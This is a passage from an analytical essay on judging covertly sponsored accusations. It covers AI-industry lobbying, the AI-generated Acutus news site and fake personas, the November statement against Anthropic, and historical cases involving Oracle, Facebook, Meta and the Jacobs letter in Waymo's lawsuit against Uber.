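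Grants from Anthropic's backers are harder to interpret. Many groups that warn about AI have taken money from an Anthropic investor, because two early ones, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also among the largest funders of AI safety work. In the most visible cases, this funding has not given Anthropic control over the groups. Moskovitz's philanthropy gave millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In November 2026 the leaders of both organisations signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

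Money can also influence a group without anyone giving an order. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that numerous safety groups had privately agreed with the November statement but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding (quoted in Dellinger 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*). Hendrycks did not name the groups, and he had an obvious interest in explaining why more had not signed. Still, this kind of dependence would be hard to see from outside, because its main effect is to keep people quiet.

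The funding links are real and partly public. Anthropic and some safety groups have supported the same bills. They may have coordinated, but lobbying together in the open is ordinary politics. There is good evidence that at least two prominent groups are not controlled by a rival developer. Legislators cannot use any of these findings to judge whether a particular safety rule would work.

### Leading the Future and the Acutus site

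The best-documented deception in these disputes targeted safety advocates and involved contractors for Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums for election spending if it does not coordinate with candidates). Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that it had raised $75.8 million by the end of June 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. The super PAC has a sister nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

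In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Calvin for comment on a Tennessee AI bill, for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who could find no sign of such a reporter. Johnston then examined the site in detail in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026).

He showed convincingly that software produced most of it. Code that any visitor could open in a browser included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer". Acutus published 42 of its 94 articles even though its automated reviewer still marked them as needing revision. An AI detector classed all but three articles as wholly or partly machine-written, but detectors make mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than the code.

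Johnston said that his account of who was behind the site was an inference. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. These connections are real, but they do not show that the super PAC's money reached Acutus. Only about 15 per cent of the site's articles concerned AI. Others helped drug makers, the cryptocurrency lobby and Republican Senate candidates, which looks more like the work of a public relations firm serving several clients than a site built for one.

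Johnston's headline said that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site, which went further than his evidence. Others were careful about the connection, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called it "not a smoking gun". Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* repeated Johnston's findings without adding any evidence to corroborate them.

Leading the Future said that a third-party vendor had used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Leading the Future had no reason to invent this, so the statement is good evidence of a commercial connection that Johnston had only inferred. It does not show what the vendor used Acutus for, and nobody has proved that the super PAC's leaders knew. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) noted in August that Acutus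 had published nothing since the exposure.

Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of them and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Build American AI admitted in June that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts Johnston and Lorenz had exposed.

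This admission establishes that a contractor for the group ran fake personas, but not who approved the violent posts or whether the aim was to discredit safety advocates. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presented both the super PAC's funding and that aim as fact. The aim is a natural reading of an account like John Doomer, but it is still a guess.

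### OpenAI's connection to the super PAC

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also condemned astroturfing, or faking grassroots support.

A month earlier Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He also wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say" but dealt with Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run the super PAC Leading the Future. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build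 American AI.

Leamer's texts are hard to dismiss because he was in a position to know and was getting himself into trouble by sending them. He may, however, have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Build American AI's donor list would settle the matter, but it is secret.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the super PAC Leading the Future, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on setting it up. OpenAI says Lehane has no current involvement. The evidence that OpenAI controls the super PAC is mixed. Leading the Future spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, then endorsed the Act around the time OpenAI was promoting it as a model for federal law. It could have been following OpenAI's lead, or adapting to a law that had already passed. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans,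 has argued against state AI laws.

Not all OpenAI employees accept the company's distinction between itself and its president. Some pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, and Fearn reported that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules. It can therefore be misleading to treat a developer, its leaders and its staff as a single political actor.

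Johnston has his own interests, since OpenAI subpoenaed him and he campaigns for AI regulation. These interests matter little for his findings about the code, which other people could inspect, but more for his judgement about how far up the chain responsibility goes.

Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) analyzed more than 10,000 tweets attacking safety advocates. The attacks surged in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Many posters claimed that AI safety was a paid campaign, and some said it served to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston found that accounts tied to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, other industry groups and the White House did much to spread this story. But he chose keywords and accounts that fitted the narrative he was studying, so his sample cannot show what share of the critics were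 independent. He acknowledged that some critics had no known industry ties and that many safety groups are well funded too.

Payment is easier to prove than coordination among people who already agree, but much of the evidence of payment is still indirect. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded in November that more than 80 influencers had likely taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one had a disclosure naming Build American AI.

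### The November statement and its signers

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using a safety brand to attract investors. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic still raised over $81 billion, a record for a share offering.

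Some signers had commercial or political reasons to want Anthropic weaker. Igor Babuschkin co-founded its competitor xAI, though he left in 2025 to start a firm investing in AI safety research. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly shared models. Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for building AI as fast as possible, fears that Anthropic will bind others to safety requirements. According to Dellinger, Verdon has also blamed Anthropic for the ousting of Nvidia's chief executive, without public evidence. Hendrycks, the organiser, has advised xAI on safety. Other signers, such as the novelist Joanne Harris and several professors of pure mathematics, have no obvious stake in which AI company wins.

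There is no evidence that a rival developer paid for or controlled the statement. The signers coordinated openly, and the organisers chose a date when investors would be paying attention. Many signers' affiliations appear beside their names, so readers can take them into account, which they could not do with a hidden sponsor. For example, readers can see that Babuschkin co-founded xAI and discount his signature if they see fit.

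Anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy to check whether the company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, so it hardly matters if a signer stands to gain from the charge. "Quietly" describes the change poorly, though, because Anthropic defended it in public.

The verdict that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" is different because no document can settle it. Readers who cannot judge for themselves will rely on the signers' reputations, so it matters what each signer knows and stands to gain. A Fields Medal gives its holder no special knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards. The number of signers adds less support than it seems to, since most relied on the same public information.

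Agreement among people with opposing interests can be strong evidence if they agree about the same thing. The Center for AI Safety and Verdon make opposite complaints about "self-serving regulation". The Center accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*, whereas Verdon complains that Anthropic wants rules that are too strict. The phrase is vague enough for both to sign, so their signatures do not corroborate each other on that point.

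A signer's published reasons are more useful than the signature. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, under the username So8res (2026). AI leaders say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares argued that anyone who accepts that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders have not. Readers can test that argument against what Anthropic has done without deciding whether to trust Soares.

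## Oracle, Facebook and Meta: hired campaigns against technology rivals

Technology companies were hiring outsiders to damage their rivals long before AI developers began accusing one another. In 1999 Oracle hired detectives to investigate groups defending Microsoft. Facebook, whose parent company became Meta in 2021, hired firms to promote damaging stories about Google in 2011, about Google, Apple and its own critics by 2018, and about TikTok in 2021 and 2022. The sponsors hid their role in all four campaigns. The campaigns show that a secretly sponsored claim can be true or false, since Oracle's main claim was accurate and Meta's contractor promoted a hoax.

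### Oracle's detectives

On 2 June 1999, as the government's antitrust trial of Microsoft resumed, the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank in Oakland, California, ran full-page advertisements in the New York Times and the Washington Post. They carried a letter, signed by 240 academics, arguing that antitrust prosecutions harmed consumers. That month Oracle, which competed with Microsoft in database software, hired the detective agency Investigative Group International (IGI) to look into the institute.

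The New York Times revealed in September that Microsoft had paid for the advertisements. *'Unbiased' Ads for Microsoft Came at a Price* (Brinkley, 1999) drew on internal documents, including a bill for $153,868.67 from the institute to Microsoft for the advertisements and travel to a press conference. The institute's president, David Theroux, had said that the money came from general funds and that Microsoft was an ordinary member paying about $10,000 a year. But the institute's accounts recorded $203,217 in contributions from Microsoft for the year.

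The Los Angeles Times' *Pro-Microsoft Ads Were Funded by Software Giant* (1999) reported that Microsoft and the Independent Institute both confirmed that Microsoft had paid for the ads. In a published reply, the institute called the documents stolen and incomplete and denied that Microsoft had any say in its work. It put Microsoft's share of its revenue at about 8 per cent. Brinkley's article gave 20 per cent, but counted only outside donations. Theroux also conceded that he had told Microsoft what the ads cost and later used some of its money to cover them.

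Oracle went further and called the institute a front. There is strong evidence of hidden funding but only weak evidence that Microsoft controlled the institute. The institute had published a book on antitrust by 1990, well before the Microsoft case. One signatory, the economist Simon Hakim, said he would not have taken part if he had known about the money.

CNNfn's *Microsoft trash caper widens* (2000) reported that IGI also collected the rubbish of the National Taxpayers Union, a lobbying group. The group had published a study estimating that public pension funds lost $38.6 billion when Microsoft's share price fell. According to Linux Today, the Wall Street Journal then revealed that the group had received more than $200,000 from Microsoft.

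Oracle's secret came out because of a clumsy attempt to buy the trash of another group, the Association for Competitive Technology. A Washington Post article in FreedomWorks' *Bids Reported for Trash of Microsoft Ally* reported that a woman offered two cleaners about $50 each for the association's waste paper. When they declined, she offered $500 each and $200 for their supervisor, the $1,200 total that newspapers reported. They declined again. She had used a key from another tenant, whose credit application listed an investigator with past links to IGI, according to the New York Times report in FreedomWorks' *Oracle Hired a Detective Agency To Investigate Microsoft’s Allies*.

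On 27 June 2000 Oracle admitted hiring the agency. It said it had insisted on legal methods and knew only what the press had reported about the offer to the cleaners. Two of the groups that IGI had investigated also reported stolen laptops and suspected that newspapers had obtained documents from them. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, denied any involvement, and the groups produced no proof of it.

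Ellison did not otherwise apologise. Time reported that he called the investigation a "civic duty", although he admitted that going through garbage was unsavoury. He also did not object to Oracle leaking its findings to selected media outlets for more than a year, according to an Associated Press interview in FreedomWorks' *In AP Interview, Oracle CEO Larry Ellison defends Microsoft probe*. Oracle was therefore probably the "Microsoft adversary" that supplied the documents in Brinkley's article, though the newspaper would not identify its source.

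Microsoft (2000) replied that its competitors were running a "massive and ongoing campaign" to tarnish it and bring about government intervention. It said Oracle had funded groups that attacked Microsoft, and named four. The statement did not dispute that Microsoft had paid its own defenders, and the company declined to say how much.

Ellison had a reasonable case that the public should know when a defendant pays for apparently independent support during its trial. But Oracle could have informed the public by publishing the documents under its own name. It also investigated only the groups on Microsoft's side.

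### Facebook's privacy stories about Google

In May 2011 two publicists at Burson-Marsteller, a large public relations firm, began offering journalists and privacy experts a story about Google. They claimed that Social Circle, a little-known Google feature that suggested connections between people, violated users' privacy. They did not say that Facebook was their client.

One of them, John Mercurio, offered to ghost-write an opinion article for Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher who had worked for the Federal Trade Commission, and to help place it in the Washington Post or elsewhere. Soghoian refused and published the emails. The other, Jim Goldman, took the story to USA Today, whose reporters found it "largely untrue", according to the newspaper's account on Consumer Watchdog's website. The Benton Institute's *PR Firm's Attempt To Plant Anti-Google Privacy Story Backfires* noted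 that Soghoian also thought the complaint had little substance.

These checks are good evidence against the claim because Soghoian and the reporters had the skill to test it and no apparent stake in protecting Google. A columnist with less technical knowledge might have published Mercurio's article under their own name.

Facebook admitted its role within days. It denied intending a smear campaign and said it had wanted to prompt investigations into how Google collected data, but conceded that it should have been open about its involvement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Smear campaign has Facebook's face red* (2011). Marketing-Interactive reported that a Facebook spokesman also said Google might be improperly using data it had scraped about Facebook's users, which Facebook considered a breach of its terms of service. Facebook was entitled to make that complaint, but the publicists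 had instead pitched a broader privacy claim that was harder to defend.

Burson-Marsteller said that Facebook had asked not to be named as the client and that the firm should not have accepted the job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Burson-Marsteller says it shouldn’t have pitched negative Google stories secretly for Facebook* (2011). The two companies stopped working together. Adweek's *The Many Layers of the B-M/Facebook Smear Story* reported that the firm would give all its staff, including the publicists, another copy of its code of ethics.

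### Definers and Facebook's critics

By 2018 Facebook was using another firm, the Republican consultancy Definers Public Affairs, for similar work. That November, The New York Times reported that Definers had promoted negative stories about Google and Apple. Definers had also tried to discredit activists protesting against Facebook, partly by linking them to George Soros, a billionaire who funds liberal causes.

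Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications and policy, confirmed much of this in an internal memo. He said his team had asked Definers to push negative narratives about competitors and to look into Soros, but he denied asking the firm to create or distribute fake news, according to the Holmes Report (2018). MediaPost quoted him arguing that Facebook would have been irresponsible not to understand its critics' potential conflicts of interest. Seven years later, OpenAI gave a similar reason for its subpoenas to nonprofits.

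Schrage's argument justifies research better than it justifies Facebook's use of the results. If a critic has taken money from Soros's foundation, reporters can confirm it, and readers may want to know. But a reader who isn't told that Facebook supplied the information learns about the critic's conflict of interest and not Facebook's. The choice of Soros made this worse. Many people considered the work antisemitic, while Facebook was lobbying a Jewish civil rights group to describe some criticism of the company as antisemitic, according to the New York Times passage in Mediaite's *Facebook Acknowledges They Asked Firm to Do Work on George Soros*.

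Mark Zuckerberg said he learned about Definers from the newspaper and ended the contract at once. He told reporters that such tactics "might be normal in Washington" but that he did not want Facebook associated with them (Fortune, 2018). Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, denied involvement in hiring the firm but later conceded that some of its work had reached her, according to Price in *Facebook's outgoing policy and comms boss says he's to blame*. Schrage accepted responsibility, but CNN's *Outgoing Facebook exec takes the fall for targeting George Soros* (2018) pointed out that he had already announced he was leaving. He also said he had approved hiring similar firms, so Facebook may have continued the practice after ending the Definers contract.

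### Meta and the TikTok challenges

In March 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta was paying the consulting firm Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. The report, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022), relied on internal emails. In one, a director at the firm wanted to convey that Meta was only "the current punching bag" and that TikTok was "the real threat". In another, the firm asked for local political reporters who could serve as a back channel. Targeted Victory's chief executive later co-founded the AI super PAC Leading the Future.

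Targeted Victory worked with dozens of other public relations firms. It helped place a letter in the Denver Post from a "concerned" new parent who supported the Colorado attorney general's decision to join an investigation of TikTok. Staff also kept a shared document called "Bad TikTok Clips", with links to local news stories about dangerous teenage trends, and encouraged local operatives to promote the stories. Two of these trends were very different, and the Post's report blurred the difference.

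The "devious licks" trend, in which students filmed themselves stealing or damaging school property, was real. The Post said that rumours of it had first spread on Facebook, which appears to be wrong. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Slap a Teacher*, a research case study, traced the trend to a TikTok video of stolen face masks posted on 1 September 2021. The hashtag had more than 235 million views by the time TikTok banned it two weeks later. NBC Boston's *TikTok Bans ‘Devious Licks’ Videos of Students Allegedly Stealing School Property* reported that TikTok had confirmed the ban. This confirmation is excellent evidence that the videos were on TikTok, because the company would have preferred to deny it, though it does not prove where the trend began. Even after the ban, NPR easily found vandalism videos on TikTok under altered spellings, according to Michigan Public (2021).

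The "slap a teacher" challenge was a hoax. A student in Fresno County, California, gave a teacher a calendar of supposed monthly TikTok challenges, which included hitting a member of staff in October. Nobody knows who wrote it. On 22 September a school principal posted it to a private Facebook group for principals. By that night an Idaho police officer, who doubted the list but shared it as a precaution, had posted it on a public Facebook page with more than 42,000 followers. The Casebook found no evidence that the challenge ever existed on TikTok.

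Journalists did much of the damage themselves. Of the 103 articles the researchers reviewed that mentioned "slap a teacher", 61 did not tell readers that there was no such challenge on TikTok. The Washington Post had also linked an assault on a teacher to the rumour. Connecticut's attorney general wrote to TikTok about it on 4 October, and a congressman also wrote four days later.

In October, Targeted Victory promoted a local news report from Hawaii about the supposed challenge. The Casebook says the firm turned the rumour into a viral campaign, but its own timeline makes that doubtful, since the rumour had reached television stations, a large teachers' union and the attorney general by 5 October. It is safer to say that Meta's contractor amplified a false story that was already spreading. This still wasted the time of TikTok's safety teams, who had to search for videos that did not exist,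 according to Platformer's *The lesson Facebook won't learn*.

Meta did not deny paying the firm. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that all platforms should face scrutiny in keeping with their growing success. Zac Moffatt, Targeted Victory's chief executive, said that the key points of the Post's report were false. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Dirty Tricks Campaign Against TikTok* found most of his objections weak but agreed that the Post's earlier coverage of TikTok scares had been careless.

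### What hiding the sponsor did to the claims

| Campaign | Sponsor | Accuracy of the claims | How the sponsor came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and IGI, 1999–2000 | Hidden for a year | True that Microsoft funded the groups; unproven that it controlled them | The offer to the cleaners led reporters to IGI, and Oracle then admitted hiring it | Bad publicity; no reported charges |
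| Facebook and Burson-Marsteller, 2011 | Hidden | USA Today found the privacy story largely untrue | Soghoian published the pitch, and Facebook then admitted its role | Contract ended; publicists received the ethics code again |
| Facebook and Definers, by 2018 | Largely hidden from the public | Varied; a link to Soros could be real without answering the criticism | New York Times investigation | Contract ended; a departing executive took the blame |
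| Meta and Targeted Victory, 2021–2022 | Hidden | "Devious licks" was real; "slap a teacher" was a hoax | The Washington Post obtained internal emails | Bad publicity; no reported penalty |

Oracle's secrecy undermined a claim that was mostly right. A columnist in Computerworld (2000) wrote that the affair had backfired because reporters spent more time questioning Ellison about his company's ethics than looking into what Microsoft had done. Theroux argued that nobody could trust people who used such methods, though he had confirmed the payment himself.

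The reporters were fair to Oracle. As with the file on Altman, readers cannot tell what a hidden sponsor has left out. When they learn who the sponsor is, they have to reconsider everything they accepted earlier, including the parts that were sound. Oracle would have lost little by disclosing its role from the start, because the bill to Microsoft was persuasive no matter who produced it.

Secrecy can also lead people to suspect the wrong company. In the days before Oracle's admission, attention turned to America Online, another Microsoft competitor, because one of its executives sat on an IGI advisory board. America Online called the inference "ridiculous and untrue", according to CNNfn's *Microsoft trash caper* (2000).

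Meta's campaign gave TikTok an easy way to dismiss accurate complaints. After the Post's report, a TikTok spokesperson objected to the promotion of "alleged trends that have not been found on the platform". That was true of "slap a teacher", but TikTok had banned "devious licks" six months earlier. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, accused Facebook of fanning "the devious licks hoax", although students had been stealing from their schools. In some emails, the firm also raised reasonable questions about TikTok's Chinese ownership, and anyone who asked them afterwards risked sounding like part of Meta's campaign.

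Journalists can reduce this harm without naming a source. Brinkley described his source as a Microsoft adversary, which warned readers about the motive while protecting the person's identity. Readers of the Denver Post letter had no such warning and could easily have taken it as the view of one more independent parent.

### How little it cost

Ellison thought Oracle had paid IGI less than $100,000. Police in Washington did not investigate the offer to the cleaners, because buying rubbish is not illegal. According to FreedomWorks' *Oracle ‘out to expose’ Microsoft*, the Association for Competitive Technology's president considered legal action and Senator Patty Murray said Americans were repulsed by such snooping, but Ellison promised to keep helping Microsoft with its "full-disclosure problem".

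Facebook's penalties were no heavier. Ending a contract does little harm to a company that can hire another firm, and in 2011 and 2018 much of the blame fell on the publicists and on an executive who was already leaving. The Associated Press (2022) linked Meta's campaign against TikTok to both earlier episodes and described the tactics as similar. Embarrassment evidently did not deter the company. Meta spent more than $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021, so it could easily afford a consultancy.

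The risk of discovery may not have deterred these sponsors much either. They were exposed because two cleaners turned down $500 each, a researcher published his emails, and people inside or close to the campaigns talked to newspapers. A campaign whose targets took the money or accepted the ghost-written article would probably have stayed secret, so the known cases don't show how common such campaigns are or how often they succeed.

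## The Jacobs letter in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber

Oracle and Facebook hid their part in accusing rivals, but Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used an accusation openly in a lawsuit against the ride-hailing company Uber. Former Uber employee Richard Jacobs had accused Uber of espionage, hacking and destroying evidence in a 37-page letter from his lawyer. Uber did not give Waymo the letter, which looked devastating for Uber when prosecutors told the judge about it in November 2017. Jacobs then backed away, under oath, from the allegation that mattered most to Waymo. The judge, William Alsup, had to decide how much of the rest a jury should hear.

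Waymo had sued in February 2017, claiming that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber soon bought. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets, and searches of its systems had not found them. By October, Judge Alsup doubted that Waymo could prove its case, according to Fortune's *Judge Voices Skepticism About Waymo’s Trade Secrets Case Against Uber* (2017).

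Nothing indicates that Waymo solicited the letter or knew of it before prosecutors disclosed it. The letter's claims became a competitor's allegations only when Waymo used them in court.

### What Jacobs saw and what his lawyer added

Jacobs managed an intelligence team in Uber's security department until his boss, Mat Henley, demoted him in February 2017. Jacobs resigned on 14 April in an email accusing his colleagues of illegal practices. Angela Padilla, a senior Uber lawyer, asked to interview him. His lawyer, Clayton Halunen, refused and sent her the letter on 5 May, so Uber received a lawyer's account instead of a chance to question Jacobs. The letter is attached to the *Order and Public Refiling of Dkt. No. 2307-2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017). Halunen was seeking a settlement for Jacobs, and the letter included figures for lost pay and a warning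 about punitive damages.

Some of the allegations came from Jacobs's own experience. He had attended a training session where Craig Clark, a lawyer for the security department, coached staff to label documents as legally privileged to keep them out of lawsuits. He had also proposed a central database of intelligence reports, and by his account Clark objected because it would create a paper trail that opponents could obtain. Other people attended these meetings and could confirm or contradict him.

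The bribery allegation had a much weaker basis. Halunen wrote that Jacobs had "heard about" Uber bribing foreign officials, and that he expected discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, to confirm it.

The passage on Waymo was also weak. Halunen wrote that Jacobs was "aware" of Uber stealing Waymo's trade secrets, but the details that followed did not show any theft. Ed Russo, a colleague, had given a talk about keeping two chief executives' meetings secret before one company bought the other. Russo presented the story as fiction, but Jacobs and others "assumed" he meant Otto. Russo and two colleagues had also gone to Pittsburgh to teach Uber's self-driving team about disappearing messages, untraceable devices and privilege labels. Halunen concluded that this corroborated Google's theory that Otto was a shell for stealing Waymo's technology. But companies often keep acquisition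 talks secret, and Uber could have had other things to hide.

Halunen also cited a Wired article, published two days earlier, about Waymo's difficulty in tracing its files at Uber. The letter fitted Waymo's case partly because he had been reading about it.

Jacobs's lawyer, Halunen, had a large financial interest in how alarming the letter was. Uber settled with Jacobs that August, and reports of the amount differ mainly in whether they include the lawyer's share. Courthouse News gave $4.5 million, which was Jacobs's part, while Somerville (2017), in *Uber should have given court an ex-employee's letter about 'fraud and theft'*, gave $7.5 million. Fortune's *A New Letter in Uber’s Courtroom Fight Against Alphabet’s Waymo Raises Questions* (2017) has the fullest breakdown: $4.5 million for Jacobs, including a consulting contract, and $3 million for his lawyer. Halunen said he usually took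 40 per cent of what his clients won, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Attorney Calls Former Employee’s Allegations Of Corporate Espionage “Extortionate”*, and $3 million is 40 per cent of $7.5 million.

### How withholding the letter made it look stronger

Padilla passed the letter to Uber's compliance team, and board members also received it, but she did not give it to the lawyers defending Uber against Waymo. She testified that the compliance team had told her not to disclose such "fantastical" allegations until someone substantiated them, and that she had expected Uber's lawyers to find the letter in her inbox if it was relevant. Uber gave the letter to the Justice Department in June to pre-empt Jacobs, but Waymo, which the letter named, still did not have it months later.

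On 22 November, twelve days before the trial was due to start, prosecutors told Alsup what Jacobs had alleged. Axios' *A mysterious letter delayed the Uber-Waymo trial* (2017) explained that the allegations seemed so important because they appeared to show why Waymo's files had never turned up on Uber's computers. The failed searches had previously counted in Uber's favour, but now they looked like the result of using disappearing messages and untraceable computers to hide a theft. The same reasoning could make an innocent company look guilty, because a search of its computers would also find nothing.

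Uber's silence about the letter then seemed to confirm what it alleged. SiliconANGLE's *Judge delays Uber-Waymo trial again, ‘can no longer trust’ what Uber says* (2017) reported that Uber had lost credibility with Judge Alsup. He postponed the trial to February, saying it would be an injustice to make Waymo go to trial if even half of the letter was true.

He also told Padilla that "people don't pay that kind of money for BS". The settlement was weaker evidence than he suggested. Waymo put its damages at $1.9 billion, so $7.5 million was less than 0.5% of what Uber stood to lose in that case alone. A company already struggling with other scandals might pay that much to settle with an accuser it did not believe. Uber's decision to hire Jacobs as a consultant is harder to explain if it thought he was making everything up.

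Alsup said he took Jacobs seriously because prosecutors found him credible, according to Transport Topics' *Uber-Waymo Trial Delayed Again Following Allegations of Rogue Conduct at Uber*. But the prosecutors had interviewed Jacobs, so their opinion did not independently corroborate his claims.

In December Alsup wondered whether Uber had an excuse for not producing the letter, since the search terms the two sides were using had missed it. He referred the question to the special master, John Cooper, a lawyer helping the court with disputes over evidence. Cooper found that two of Waymo's document requests covered the letter and that Uber should have produced it, but that Uber did not have to produce the resignation email or the settlement. Logikcull's *Bombshell Jacobs Letter in Waymo-Uber Suit Unsealed* quotes Cooper's explanation that the parties had never agreed to hand over only what the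 search terms found, and that Uber needed no help finding this document: "This needle was in Uber's hands the whole time." He did not rule on whether Jacobs's claims were true.

### What Jacobs said under oath

Jacobs testified on 28 November. He stood by what he had seen himself, describing legal training on privilege markings and the use of encrypted messages "intended to destroy communications that might be considered sensitive". Fortune's *A Federal Judge Scolds Uber in Court Amid Its Legal Battle* (2017) reported that he also said one Uber team existed to acquire trade secrets and other competitive intelligence, but that he had learned this from his manager and colleagues.

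Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* reported that Jacobs backtracked on his claim that he knew of Uber using covert tactics to steal Waymo's trade secrets. Somerville wrote that Jacobs recanted it. Jacobs explained that he had not had much time to review the letter before Halunen sent it.

Jacobs also greatly softened the accusation of crime. Halunen had listed criminal statutes and asserted that the activities were "actual violations of law". Jacobs said of his team's work, "I did not believe it was patently illegal." He still made a serious complaint, saying the work had struck him as overly aggressive and invasive.

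Uber's witnesses testified that Jacobs had tried to extort money when he sensed that he was about to lose his job. Axios' *Uber pushes back on ex-employee's claims in Waymo case* (2017), which reported their testimony, called him disgruntled. Padilla said that Jacobs had sent confidential documents to his personal email to blow the whistle, which fits poorly with the idea that he only wanted money. Jacobs denied being a poor performer and said he had received no negative feedback before his demotion.

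If Uber had produced the letter when Waymo asked for such documents, Waymo could have questioned Jacobs months earlier. His claim about Waymo's trade secrets, which delayed the trial, would probably have been discredited in a routine deposition.

### What Alsup would let the jury hear

Alsup gave Waymo extra time to investigate the letter and ordered it to submit an offer of proof by 12 January 2018. An offer of proof describes the evidence a party wants to present and what that evidence would show, so the judge can rule on it before jurors hear it. Waymo filed a 47-page offer, and Uber filed a 64-page response.

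Waymo's main difficulty was hearsay. A statement made outside court is hearsay if a party uses it to prove that its content is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the jury cannot watch the speaker answer questions. Parts of the letter were hearsay three times over, because Halunen had written down what Jacobs said his colleagues had told him. Waymo needed witnesses who knew the facts themselves. Alsup had asked Waymo to name them and explain how it would overcome hearsay objections, but Waymo gave him what he called a "bare-bones chart" with boilerplate summaries of the rules.

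The judge set out his decision in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber’s Litigation Misconduct* (2018), dated 29 January. He wrote that the trial was about eight alleged trade secrets, not Uber's corporate culture. Waymo could use evidence of misconduct that reasonably bore on its claims, but not evidence that "vilifies Uber without proving much else". He relied heavily on Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value.

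| Subject | Ruling | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's efforts to learn technical details of Waymo's cars | Allowed | Relevant to Uber's state of mind; Waymo needed qualified witnesses |
| Disappearing messages | Allowed | Could explain why Waymo had found so little; Waymo needed qualified witnesses |
| Surveillance of other competitors | Closed to Waymo, open to Uber in reply | Too remote from Waymo's claims, but Uber could argue that it spied on everyone |
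| Untraceable devices | Excluded | Waymo's claims did not involve the two teams that used them |
| Uber's internal use of privilege labels | Excluded | Other evidence made the same point, and Uber's trial lawyers had decided separately what to produce |
| Other allegations, such as bribery | Excluded | Rule 403 |
| The letter, resignation email and settlement | Excluded, with narrow exceptions | If Jacobs testified, Waymo could use passages that contradicted him |
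| Uber's failure to produce the letter | Alsup would probably tell the jury if either side raised the letter | Jurors could hold it against Uber, but need not |

Alsup tested relevance as well as reliability, since a well-supported allegation may prove nothing about the breach in dispute. He excluded the subject of training on privilege labels because it would add little to Waymo's case, even though it was one of the things Jacobs knew best and had described under oath.

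He also treated Uber's concealment of the letter as a separate question from whether it was true. At a hearing on 4 December, he had said that if Uber had concealed the letter, it "could come in for cover-up, even if it's not true". Ignoring the concealment would reward Uber for it, but assuming in response that the allegations were true would treat Jacobs's hearsay as proof.

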